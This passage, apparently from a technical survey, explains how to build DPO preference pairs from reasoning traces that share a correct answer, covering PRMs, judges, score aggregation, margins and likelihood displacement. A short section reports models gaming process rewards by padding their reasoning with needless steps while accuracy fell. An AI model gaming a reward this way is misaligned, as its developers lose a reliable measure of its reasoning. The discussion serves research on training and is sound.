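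To label same-answer pairs correctly, the PRM must score the flawed trace lower than the sound one. On Omni-MATH, the 72-billion-parameter PRM found the faulty step in 64.5% of the flawed traces with correct answers, and passed 78.8% of the clean traces. If its verdicts on the two traces are independent, it ranks the clean trace higher at least 51% of the time and the flawed one higher at most 8% of the time. The rest are ties, which would have to be broken using the exact scores. The corresponding rates for the average LLM judge in the physics study were 34% and 17%, though on different problems.

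Human labels have since kept some of their advantage. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several ways of training a PRM and finds that training on pseudo-labels gives a very low F1 on ProcessBench. The paper's method beats the PRM of Zhang and colleagues on MATH but not overall, and the paper concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports that most step labels still come from human annotators or rollouts, though its own are grounded in the formal proof language Lean.

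In 2024, prompted language models were already better than most PRMs at finding errors in ProcessBench solutions. Zheng and colleagues reported an F1 of 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini and 31.5 for the original Math-Shepherd PRM. But 1,700 of the benchmark's 2,221 faulty solutions have wrong answers, so a high F1 doesn't show that a scorer can find the errors in the other 521, which have correct answers.

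### Ratings on named qualities

An LLM judge can also rate a trace on several qualities at once. For example, Lee, Zhou and colleagues use five in *Decomposing the Delta*. Under the labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), a step counts as good only if it is correct, easy to verify, appropriate to the steps before it and insightful. A correct step that adds little, such as one that repeats earlier information, counts only as OK.

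The 16/64 cancellation fails the first criterion, which requires a step to align with known principles. But under the instructions, a step is also marked as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, so a difficult calculation with no mistakes could get the same label as the cancellation. This rule makes sense for producing readable explanations, but the resulting score partly measures how easily a reader can check the steps.

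The qualities rated can also depend on what a step is for. *FaithMed* (2026), which trains models to answer medical questions from evidence, uses five dimensions: asking, acquiring, appraising, applying and assessing. A search step is rated on how it acquires evidence, and an answer step on how it assesses the result. The method then combines the ratings that apply to a step into one number and compares it with the numbers for other steps taken in a similar situation.

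Combining soundness with other ratings is risky. Suppose a judge rates soundness, completeness, clarity and concision from 1 to 5. A solution that relies on an invalid cancellation gets 1, 4, 5 and 5, an average of 3.75. A correct but rambling division gets 5, 5, 2 and 2, an average of 3.5. Averaging ranks the invalid solution higher, even though the judge spotted the error and gave it the lowest mark for soundness. It is safer to rank by soundness first and use the other ratings only to break ties.

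### The model's own probabilities

Some scores need no judge and no step labels. The simplest is the average log probability that the model gives to the words of a trace. This measures how typical the text is for that model, so a fluent mistake can score well. For example, if the model often cancels common factors, then when it simplifies 16/64, the wrong step "cancel the 6" may be just as probable as the correct step "divide by 16".

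Information gain measures how much a step $s_t$ raises the model's probability of the correct answer $a$:

$$\text{gain}(s_t) = \log P(a \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_t) - \log P(a \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

Suppose the model gives 1/4 a probability of 0.60 before any working. After the line with the division, the probability is 0.99 and the information gain is 0.50. Both figures are the same after the line with the cancellation, because 1/4 is already written. The model's probability of the correct answer is another estimate of the chance of success, so it has the same limitation as rollouts. Some methods for building pairs use information gain, and Yang and colleagues' probability-consistency method also uses the model's own probabilities.

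A third kind of score uses the log-ratio from the DPO loss. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its parts, so the log-ratio splits into one term per step:

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})}$$

To build an implicit PRM, a developer trains a model on outcome labels for whole responses, then uses each term in a response's score as the score of the corresponding step. This avoids labelling individual steps, but nothing in the training data shows which step deserves the credit. Two of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested, both called EurusPRM, are of this type. On Omni-MATH, the second version found the faulty step in 20.8% of the flawed traces with correct answers, but passed only 19.1% of the clean traces. At that cut-off, its flags are almost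 no help in telling whether a trace is sound.

### Length

Length is the easiest score to compute, and a developer may use it by accident. For 16/64, the cancellation takes fewer words than the division, so a developer who prefers short traces will choose the wrong response. Preferring long traces corrects this choice, but would also favour a padded cancellation over a brief division.

The statistical case for preferring shorter traces is weak. In ProcessBench, faulty solutions to Omni-MATH problems average 8.6 steps and error-free ones 7.4, but for OlympiadBench problems the averages are 8.9 and 8.7. Most of these faulty solutions have wrong answers, so the difference could be smaller or absent among solutions with correct answers.

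Even the number of steps in a solution depends partly on formatting. Zheng and colleagues found that some models inserted so many blank lines that a single thought became several steps, while others put a whole argument in one step, so they had a language model divide all the solutions again before annotators saw them.

### From step scores to one score

Labelling a preference pair requires one score per trace, but a PRM gives one per step. Developers usually combine the step scores by multiplying them or by taking the lowest or the last. Some use the ordinary average or the geometric mean, which is the $T$-th root of the product for a trace of $T$ steps.

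The choice can change the ranking. Suppose trace A has four steps scoring 0.90 each, trace B has ten steps scoring 0.95 each, and trace C has three steps scoring 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.656 | 0.599 | 0.588 | A, B, C |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | B, A, C |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | C, B, A |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.838 | B, A, C |
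| Average | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 | B, A, C |

The product has the clearest meaning. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole trace is correct. B ranks below A because ten steps offer more chances for a mistake than four. With such scores, the product also doesn't depend on where the line breaks fall. If B had the same content in two long steps, each would score 0.774 and the product would still be 0.599. The minimum, however, would drop from 0.95 to 0.774, and ranking by the minimum would then put A ahead of B.

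Real PRMs don't produce such consistent scores. If a PRM gives about 0.95 to any step that looks fine, the product mostly penalises length. B could then overtake A by leaving out two steps, because eight factors of 0.95 multiply to 0.663. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) tests whether the choice from a pool of traces changes after one trace loses a step and is rescored. The choice changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of PRM and benchmark.

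The geometric mean and the average have the opposite weakness, since extra easy steps can hide a bad one. If C gained ten trivial steps that each scored 0.99, its geometric mean would rise from 0.838 to 0.953 and its average from 0.86 to 0.96. Either score would then rank C first, although the doubtful step would still be there and the minimum would still be 0.60.

Models do learn to raise a process score by padding their reasoning. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) used PRM scores as the reward in reinforcement learning on medical questions. When the reward was the average step score, it climbed towards its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy eventually fell 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. When the reward was the minimum step score, accuracy rose above the untrained model's and stayed there. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward that was 40% step correctness led models to break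 simple operations into needless sub-steps. A model trained with DPO on a fixed set of pairs cannot exploit the scorer this way during training. But the pairs can still favour padding if some sampled traces are more padded than others, and repeated rounds of sampling and training would strengthen that preference.

Multiplying step scores makes no sense when each score estimates the chance of success, because the scores are successive estimates of the same event. For example, the estimate might be 0.5 after one step, 0.7 after the next and 1.0 after the last. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last step's score for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum of the step scores for those trained on human or judge labels. Their best-of-8 experiments support this.

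That advice makes rollout-trained PRMs of little use for same-answer pairs. The last step contains the same correct answer in both traces, so the true chance of success is 1 for each, and any gap between the two scores reflects error in the PRM's estimates. Switching to the minimum step score may not help, because in four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses.

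There is no settled convention for combining step scores into one score. Wang, Li and colleagues used the minimum in *Math-Shepherd*, while Zhang and colleagues used the product, and both groups cited Lightman and colleagues for their choice. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for PRMs that output other scores. For PRMs that read images as well as text, *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules and found the geometric mean best or nearly best. *SCAN* (2025) got better results by using the scores to weight a vote between answers, but this doesn't help when all the answers agree.

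Most of these comparisons measure how often the selected response has the right answer, so they don't show which rule best separates sound from unsound traces that reach the same answer. The minimum validity score across a trace's steps seems the best default for that purpose. One bad inference is enough to make an argument unsound, and neither padding nor leaving out good steps can raise the minimum. This rule needs steps of similar size, so a developer should divide all traces the same way before scoring them.

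The rule for combining step scores also affects which pairs meet a cut-off. A and C differ by 0.30 on the minimum but by only 0.07 on the product. A developer who requires a gap of at least 0.1 would keep this pair under the minimum and discard it under the product, although its step scores have not changed.

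## Building pairs from responses that share a correct answer

To build same-answer pairs, a developer samples several responses to each problem, sets aside those with wrong answers, scores the reasoning in the rest, and pairs responses whose scores differ by at least a set amount, the score margin δ. This margin rule for reasoning traces comes from Jiao and colleagues. Some methods have a judge compare responses directly instead of scoring them. Others create the worse response by inserting a flaw into a good one.

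### From eight samples to five pairs

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem, and an answer checker finds five correct and three wrong. The checker needs to accept equivalent forms, such as 0.25 for 1/4, or it will mark correct responses as wrong. A scorer then gives the five correct responses 0.82, 0.74, 0.70, 0.41 and 0.38.

The outcome rule sets each correct response against each wrong one, which yields 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. There are ten ways to pair the correct responses with each other, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen response. The gaps are:

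| Chosen | against 0.74 | against 0.70 | against 0.41 | against 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 0.74 | | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | | | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.41 | | | | 0.03 |

With δ = 0.3, five pairs survive. The pair of 0.70 and 0.41 misses by 0.01.

These five pairs provide less independent evidence than five pairs from five different problems. The response that scored 0.38 is the rejected one in three of them, so if the scorer misjudged its reasoning, three labels are wrong. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which builds pairs for tasks with images, limits such repetition by keeping the four pairs with the widest gaps for each prompt and letting each response appear at most twice in the whole dataset. In the example, those rules drop the pair of 0.70 and 0.38, so the two best responses are each chosen twice and the two worst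 are each rejected twice.

Many problems will yield no useful pair because every correct response is sound. The simplest remedy is to sample more. At the rate of broken arguments in the physics study, going from eight correct samples to 32 raises the chance of including a broken argument from about 10% to about 34%, if errors are independent, but takes four times as much compute.

### What a larger margin buys

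A larger δ removes pairs whose order is doubtful, but it also removes data. To put numbers on this, assume that the scorer's error on each trace follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that all true gaps were equally likely beforehand. The ten candidate pairs then give:

| δ | Pairs kept | Expected share in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 8 | 12% |
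| 0.1 | 7 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0 | – |

A margin of 0.1 loses little, because the labels on the three pairs it removes are not much more reliable than coin tosses. Going from 0.3 to 0.4 removes three of the five remaining pairs and lowers the expected noise only from 4% to 2%. The scores in this example fall into two groups, so every δ from just above 0.12 to 0.29 keeps the same six pairs. If the gaps in a real dataset show a similar break, δ should fall inside it.

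This calculation covers only random error. If a scorer consistently overrates tidy formatting, the widest score gaps may be between responses whose formatting differs most, and a larger δ will then favour pairs that reflect this bias.

The same δ also means different things for different scorers. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites a finding that a reward model's accuracy on a pair roughly follows the logistic function of the gap between its two rewards, so the order is right 57% of the time at a gap of 0.3 and 95% at a gap of 3. These figures don't carry over to process scores, which run from 0 to 1, because the rewards aren't limited to that range. But a developer can plot accuracy against gap for any scorer by having people label a few hundred same-answer pairs with gaps of different sizes.

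Some scorers produce almost no gaps between responses. When Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rate reasoning for programming tasks, it gave full marks to 573 of 600 traces. Two traces drawn at random from the 600 would tie about 91% of the time, so even a small margin would exclude most pairs.

Experiments on the size of the margin come mostly from general chat, where responses have no single correct answer. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested rating margins from one to five. Raising the margin cut the number of selected pairs 82-fold, from 148,764 to 1,815, but the win rate against GPT-4o, corrected for length, stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% and peaked at a margin of three. At higher margins, a larger share of the chosen responses also came from a stronger teacher model, so either cleaner labels or better responses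 may have made up for the lost data. The experiment had no run without a margin, though the paper cites an earlier comparison in which filtering beat training on all pairs.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that small margins work poorly, but that the widest possible gap isn't best either. With 200 samples per prompt, pairing responses that scored two standard deviations above and below the mean usually worked better than pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, by about 3 percentage points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One plausible reason is that the highest score in a large sample is often partly due to scorer error. The exact rule doesn't work with five responses. In the worked example, it would require scores near 0.97 and 0.25, and there are none.

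A developer can still train on pairs that fall below δ. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) presents versions of DPO that can learn from ties and tests them on machine translation. A model trained only on clear preferences gave tied pairs preference probabilities close to 0 or 1. Adding tied pairs to the training data moved these probabilities towards one half. In the example, the responses that scored 0.74 and 0.70 could be labelled a tie, which would discourage the model from learning whatever trivial difference separates them.

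### Near-duplicates and minimal differences

Samples from one model often differ only slightly in wording. If the responses that scored 0.82 and 0.74 are nearly identical, the pairs they form with the 0.38 response are nearly identical too, and training counts the same problem twice. The usual remedy is to measure how similar the responses are, group the similar ones, and keep one from each group.

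But this filter can delete good pairs if the developer applies it across the chosen and rejected responses. If the two solutions to 16/64 match except for the division and the cancellation, a similarity filter would delete them as duplicates. They are probably the best pair in the dataset, because they differ only in the step that matters. It is safer to remove duplicates separately within the chosen responses and within the rejected ones. Han and colleagues do something similar when they remove repeated flawed traces within each problem.

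Similarity between the two sides of a pair may even be an advantage. Yang and colleagues pair correct responses with wrong ones, but they look for the correct response that most resembles each wrong one. They sample 16 responses per problem and first shortlist the correct responses that need the fewest edits to turn into the wrong one. Then they align the tokens that the two responses share, a token being a word or part of a word. For each shared token $y_t$ they compare the probabilities that the model gave it in the two contexts:

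$$c_t = \exp\big(-\left|\log P_w(y_t) - \log P_l(y_t)\right|\big)$$

Here $P_w$ is the token's probability in the correct response and $P_l$ is its probability in the wrong one. The value $c_t$ is the smaller probability divided by the larger, so a token with probability 0.8 in one response and 0.4 in the other has a $c_t$ of 0.5. A pair's score is the sum of its $c_t$ values divided by the length of the wrong response, and the wrong response is paired with the correct response that gives the highest score.

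An example in the paper has two correct and two wrong responses to one problem, written in two styles. Pairs in the same style score 0.791 and 0.793, and pairs in different styles score 0.525 and 0.559. Random pairing would often pair responses in different styles, and the model might then learn to prefer one style.

To separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of their modified loss, Yang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary DPO on pairs from three methods. After two rounds, the model trained on their pairs scored 31.8% on MATH-500, against 30.0% with pairs selected by correct answers alone and 31.6% with pairs selected by the most frequent answer. On OlympiadBench the scores were 9.3%, 7.4% and 7.0%, in the same order, and on GSM8K all three were within 0.6 points of each other. Their pairs also gave the best result on AMC23, but that test has only 40 problems,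 and the lead was three problems over selection by correct answers and one over selection by the most frequent answer.

These gains are small, and the pairs are not same-answer pairs, but the idea is easy to apply to same-answer pairs. For each response that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning, a developer could pick the soundly reasoned response that shares the most text with it, so that the two differ mainly in the faulty step.

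### Balancing length

Developers need to check response length because a model can learn to prefer longer or shorter responses from any set of pairs in which one side tends to be longer. Outcome-labelled pairs usually have such a length difference. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that on MATH, wrong responses from the two models it tested averaged more than 6,000 tokens, while correct ones averaged fewer than 3,000. Some of that difference arises because hard questions draw both longer responses and more mistakes, which doesn't affect pairs drawn from the same problem. Still, a developer who pairs correct responses with wrong ones should expect the chosen responses to be shorter on the whole.

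Both responses in a same-answer pair are correct, so this imbalance disappears, but the scorer may introduce another. Suppose that in the worked example the three best responses have between 280 and 420 words, the 0.41 response has 150 and the 0.38 response has 520. After the cap of two appearances, four pairs remain. The chosen response is longer in two and shorter in the other two, so length doesn't predict the label. If it did, the developer could drop some pairs from the larger group, or accept only pairs whose responses are similar in length.

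Some developers use length as the label. Moonshot AI trained its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 (January 2025) on pairs in which the shorter correct response was labelled as preferred. This method needs no scorer, produces almost no ties, and makes sense if the goal is to reduce the compute used for long reasoning. But in the example, the shortest response scored 0.41, and this rule would rank it above the other four. A developer who wants responses to be both short and sound could apply the length rule only to those that pass a soundness check, here the three that scored 0.70 or more.

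### Mixing in outcome-labelled pairs

Same-answer pairs contain no wrong answers, so they don't directly teach a model to avoid them. Most developers will therefore want to add outcome-labelled pairs. If all 15 from the worked example are added to the five same-answer pairs, three quarters of the training signal for this problem still concerns whether the answer is correct. The 0.38 response would also be the winner in three outcome-labelled pairs, although it is the rejected response in three same-answer pairs. Using only the three best responses as winners avoids this conflict and leaves nine outcome-labelled pairs.

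In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model separately on correct-against-incorrect pairs and on correct-against-correct pairs. Accuracy was 57.26% with the first kind and 56.72% with the second. Because these results are so close, the ratio between the two kinds matters less for accuracy than for what else the developer wants the model to learn.

### Splitting a group by information gain

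*CoME* uses same-answer pairs only for problems where every sample is correct, so the two kinds of label don't conflict. Its agent operates a phone. At each step it summarises the screen, plans a subtask, decides on an action in words, and then issues the action itself, such as a click at certain coordinates. The researchers trained reward models to predict the correct action from the reasoning so far, and used these predictions to calculate each stage's information gain.

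For each step they sampled ten responses. If all ten were correct, they divided the responses into those in which all three reasoning stages had a positive gain and those in which at least one did not. The chosen response was the one in the first group with the highest product of total gain and action accuracy. The rejected response was the one in the second group with the lowest total gain.

This rule uses zero in place of δ. A response with gains of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01 counts as valid, and one with gains of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.01 does not. Taking the extreme response from each group usually makes the gap wider than in this example, but does not guarantee it. The responses in a pair also need not share exactly the same answer, because two clicks can both count as correct while one lands closer to the target, and the rule favours the closer one.

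The paper tested the pairs on two datasets of phone tasks, AITZ and AMEX. The table gives the percentage of actions that matched the correct one in type and detail. "Label" means that the dataset's reasoning was the chosen response for problems where all ten samples were wrong.

| Pairs in training | AITZ | AMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct against wrong | 65.93 | 72.15 |
| The same, plus correct against correct | 66.98 | 72.61 |
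| Correct against wrong, plus label against wrong | 64.07 | 71.14 |
| All three kinds | 65.96 | 70.04 |

Adding same-answer pairs raised the result in three of the four comparisons, by between 0.46 and 1.89 points. In the fourth, on AMEX with label pairs, it lowered the result by 1.10 points. On AMEX without label pairs, adding same-answer pairs also lowered the share of actions of the right type from 84.92% to 84.46%. This is modest support for same-answer pairs, especially since adding them also made the training set larger.

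### Asking a judge to compare two traces

A judge that reads both traces side by side doesn't need a calibrated score. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) built their pairs this way in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*. Their model decides, with written reasons, which of two generated images or videos fits the prompt better. A decision is correct if it matches the human preference in the dataset.

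There are only two possible decisions, so a model that guesses is right half the time. Correct decisions with poor reasons should therefore be much more common here than in mathematics, where a guess is rarely right.

For each input, the researchers sampled two evaluations. If only one was correct, it became the chosen response, and if both were wrong, they discarded the pair. If both were correct, GPT-5.2 picked the one with better reasoning, and people checked its choice. The instruction was to prefer evaluations whose criteria were more flexible and better grounded in the particular images, which selects for an approach to evaluation more than for reasoning without false steps.

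Their ablation gives accuracy on two image benchmarks and two video benchmarks:

| Version | GenAI-Bench, images | MMRB2, images | GenAI-Bench, video | MJ-Bench, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 71.5 | 67.5 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| "w/o DPO (Both correct)" | 72.0 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 70.3 |
| Full method | 73.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 72.0 |

The label of the middle row is ambiguous. It most likely means DPO without the pairs in which both evaluations were correct, in which case those pairs added between 0.8 and 1.9 points. If it means DPO on those pairs alone, they added between 0.5 and 1.2 points to the version without DPO. The effect is positive on every benchmark under both readings, but here too the amount of training data changed along with its type.

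A forced choice produces a winner even when the two traces are equally good, and unlike scores, it gives no gap that could be used to discard such pairs. One substitute is to run the comparison twice with the traces in opposite order and keep the pair only if the verdict stays the same. The judge, GPT-5.2, may also have favoured traces that resembled its own, because it had written the examples from which the model first learned to evaluate. The human check protects against obvious mistakes, but people who see a verdict before they judge may be inclined to accept it.

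### Inserting flaws on purpose

A developer can also take a sound trace and damage it. The developer then knows the fault and its position in advance, so no scorer has to decide which trace is better. This is most useful when a model rarely reasons badly on the way to a right answer. *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) reports errors in only 2 of 369 steps across 87 solutions with correct answers to GSM8K and MATH problems. Its method generates additional rejected solutions by starting from a correct one and introducing errors partway through.

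Han and colleagues built a large collection of reasoning traces with inserted flaws. They took 3,000 problems from GSM8K and 3,000 programming problems, each with a reference trace, and prompted a language model to change only a small part of the trace. Each subject has seven kinds of flaw, which for maths include arithmetic slips, wrong operations, dropped cases, confused units and unsupported jumps. In the maths half, 2,989 problems remained, with 18,764 flawed traces, or about six per problem.

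The reference traces in maths average 50 words and the flawed ones 79. Nearly all of this gap comes from one kind of flaw, meaningless filler, whose traces average 235 words. Traces with the other six kinds average 51 words, almost the same as the references. Sampled traces seldom match this closely in length without further selection.

Most methods of inserting flaws into reasoning don't produce pairs that share an answer. The maths prompt that Han and colleagues used requires the flawed trace to imply a different answer. *LEMMA* (2025) has the model continue from the error until it reaches a wrong answer, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) has a model insert one subtle error that changes the result.

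An example from that last prompt shows why it is hard to damage the reasoning while keeping the answer. Four apples at \$2 cost \$8, two oranges at \$3 cost \$6, and the total is \$14. The damaged version gives the cost of the oranges as \$5 and arrives at \$13. To keep the answer at \$14, the trace would need either the false sum 8 + 5 = 14 or a second error that cancels the first. The false sum is a contradiction that any careful reader can see. Sampled flaws behind correct answers are often much harder to notice. The violin argument, that a mute lowers the frequency because it lowers the amplitude, contains no such contradiction.

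*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) accepts this limitation and uses the edits to test whether an LLM judge reads the reasoning at all, rather than for training. The researchers took 720 solutions with correct answers and made four damaged copies of each. In two of the four, the reasoning is corrupt but the final answer stays correct.

### Hiding the answer from the scorer

Han and colleagues used their collection to train a scorer that takes only the problem and the reasoning as input, so that it could not learn to check the answer and ignore the reasoning. The LLM judge that labelled the training data had access to the final answer or program, because one of its tasks was to rate how well the reasoning supports it.

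In the maths half, hiding the answer may not stop a scorer from relying on it. The cleaning rules remove the line that announces the final answer but leave the last calculation, which usually produces the same number. Since every damaged trace was meant to lead to a wrong answer, a scorer could still do well by working out the answer each trace reaches. The judge put 13.8% of all maths traces in the top class for "answer support", close to the 13.7% that were undamaged references. The rating apparently did little more than separate traces that lead to the right answer from traces that don't.

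On 299 held-out maths problems, the scorer ranked the reference above a damaged trace 99.15% of the time. For arithmetic slips, the hardest kind of damage, the figure was 97.79%. These results are strong for flaws from the same generator, but they give little evidence of how the scorer would rank sampled traces that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

Using the scorer in training gave less encouraging results. Han and colleagues used GRPO, with one model that wrote the reasoning and a second, frozen model that turned the reasoning into a program. Training on test results alone gave an average of 52.28% on four programming benchmarks. Adding the scorer's rating to the reward lowered this to 51.55%. The average rose above the test-only result, to 54.89%, only when the researchers multiplied the rating by how much the reasoning had raised the second model's success rate.

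A high rating by itself did not help, at least on code, even though the reported validation on maths was nearly perfect. The comparison with DPO on a fixed set of pairs is loose, but the result is a good reason not to trust a scorer just because it can find flaws that another model inserted.

### Sampled or inserted flaws

Inserted flaws give clean labels, controlled length and as many pairs as the developer wants, even for problems where all samples are sound. Sampled flaws give noisier labels and far fewer pairs, but they are mistakes the model really makes. If the model would almost never write a trace with a particular inserted flaw, there is little point in making that trace less likely.

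*CoME* offers some indirect evidence that the origin of the text matters. Adding pairs whose chosen reasoning came from the dataset rather than the model lowered the results from 66.98% to 65.96% on AITZ and from 72.61% to 70.04% on AMEX. The paper attributes the drop to the difference between the dataset's text and the model's own. The dataset's text was in the chosen responses, so the result might not hold when the rejected reasoning comes from outside the model.

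Sampled flaws seem the better default for training pairs. Inserted flaws are more useful for testing the scorer before it labels anything, provided they leave the correct answer in place, and for checking that known faults produce gaps larger than δ. If a developer needs inserted flaws for training because the samples contain too few faults, it helps to insert harmless edits into some of the chosen traces too, since the model may otherwise learn to recognise the editing instead of the flaw.

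## What the training loss does with such a pair

DPO applies its loss to whole responses. In a same-answer pair, the scorer ranked only the reasoning, but the loss also covers the final answer, which is identical in both responses. Training on the pair therefore lowers the probability of a correct answer along with that of the weaker reasoning.

### Splitting the margin into reasoning and answer

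Just as it splits into steps, the log probability of a response $y$ splits into one term for the reasoning trace $z$ and one for the answer $a$ given that trace:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi(z \mid x) + \log \pi(a \mid x, z)$$

The log-ratio splits the same way. If $h(t \mid c)$ stands for the log-ratio of a text $t$ that follows a context $c$, the quantity inside the logistic function of the DPO loss becomes:

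$$m = \beta\big[h(z_w \mid x) - h(z_l \mid x)\big] + \beta\big[h(a \mid x, z_w) - h(a \mid x, z_l)\big]$$

This $m$ is the DPO margin, which is separate from the score margin δ.

Suppose that training on the 16/64 pair has so far produced these (invented) log-ratios:

| Text | Log-ratio | Probability compared with the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Division by 16 | +2.0 | 7.4 times |
| 1/4 after the division | +0.1 | 1.1 times |
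| Striking out the sixes | −1.0 | 0.37 times |
| 1/4 after the striking-out | −0.2 | 0.82 times |

The chosen response has a total log-ratio of 2.1 and the rejected response has a total of −1.2. The difference is 3.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.33, the preference probability is 0.58 and the loss is 0.54. The answers contribute 0.03 of the 0.33 margin.

If the reference model gave 1/4 a probability of 0.90 after either trace, the trained model gives it 0.99 after the trace that divides and 0.74 after the trace that strikes out the sixes. After striking out the sixes, the trained model therefore writes something other than 1/4 about a quarter of the time, even though 1/4 is correct and is also what its working leads to. This change weakens the connection between the working and the answer without discouraging the invalid step.

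The direct reduction in accuracy is small. If the model struck out the sixes 5% of the time before training, it now does so 1.8% of the time, and the lower probability of 1/4 in those cases lowers accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. The gain after the division is larger than this. The larger risk is that the model learns from thousands of such pairs to write answers that don't follow from its working.

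The two answer terms also behave differently as training continues. After the division, the probability of 1/4 can't rise above 1, so its log-ratio can't exceed 0.105. After the striking-out, the log-ratio has no lower limit. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, the slope of its log probability with respect to its raw score is $1-p$, which is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.26 at 0.74. The upward push after the division therefore weakens as the answer becomes more likely, while the downward push after the striking-out strengthens as the answer becomes less likely. Many traces already state the answer in their last line of working, so $p$ starts very close to 1 and both pushes are tiny at first.

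### Why an identical opening cancels

The two traces in a pair often begin with the same words, especially if the developer chose them to be similar. If both start with an opening $p$ and continue with $s_w$ and $s_l$, the difference between their log-ratios is:

$$\big[h(p \mid x) + h(s_w \mid x, p)\big] - \big[h(p \mid x) + h(s_l \mid x, p)\big] = h(s_w \mid x, p) - h(s_l \mid x, p)$$

The shared opening follows the same prompt in both responses, so its log-ratio is the same and cancels exactly. The answer is also worded identically in both, but it follows different reasoning, so the model assigns it different probabilities and its log-ratios don't cancel.

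The opening cancels out of the loss, so training doesn't directly change its probability. But the model uses the same weights for all the text, so an update meant for the later steps can still change it. If the opening's log-ratio falls by 3, both responses become 20 times less likely, but the margin stays at 0.33 and the loss at 0.54.

### Likelihood displacement

When likelihood displacement makes a chosen response less probable, the lost probability goes to other responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. If the chosen response simplifies 16/64 by dividing the numerator and denominator by 16, a shift to dividing both by 4 twice would be benign, while a shift to a wrong answer would be catastrophic.

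Razin and colleagues found the effect even when they trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

The explanation lies in how a language model scores the next token. It summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden embedding, and takes the inner product of this vector with a vector for each token. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In this invented example, that direction is (−2, 1) − (−3, 0) = (1, 1):

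| Token | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 1) | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 |

"No" gains 2 on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains 4 on "No". The chosen token, "No", and the rejected token, "Never", are both negative words, and subtracting one token's vector from the other's removes most of what they share. In this example, the difference points towards "Yes". A full training step also changes the token vectors, which helps "No", so whether displacement occurs depends on which effect is larger.

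For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. To test the measure, the researchers ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from general chat data. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher CHES scores and rose in groups with low scores.

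Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a low edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other, causes displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this and found that edit distance did not predict displacement, so similar wording is a weaker warning sign than similar hidden embeddings.

Length also affects the score, because nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models. If they all equalled $c$, the CHES score would be $c$ times the chosen length times the difference between the rejected and chosen lengths. A chosen response of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 500 would score $+40{,}000c$, and swapping the lengths would change the score to $-50{,}000c$. Same-answer pairs that reject padded reasoning are therefore more prone to displacement than pairs that reject terse reasoning.

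The closest parallel to same-answer pairs is an experiment on refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as preferred over other responses, and used a reward model to break ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%. Breaking the ties at random gave much the same result, so the reward model's ranking was not the cause.

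In a same-answer pair, too, both responses are of the desired kind and a secondary score decides between them. By analogy, training could move probability from correct answers to wrong ones. It doesn't have to, since a model that Lee and colleagues trained on correct-against-correct pairs came within 0.6 points of one trained on outcome-labelled pairs. But the random ties are a strong reason to discard pairs with no real difference in reasoning. A model learns nothing useful from a pair of two sound divisions, and training on it still risks displacement.

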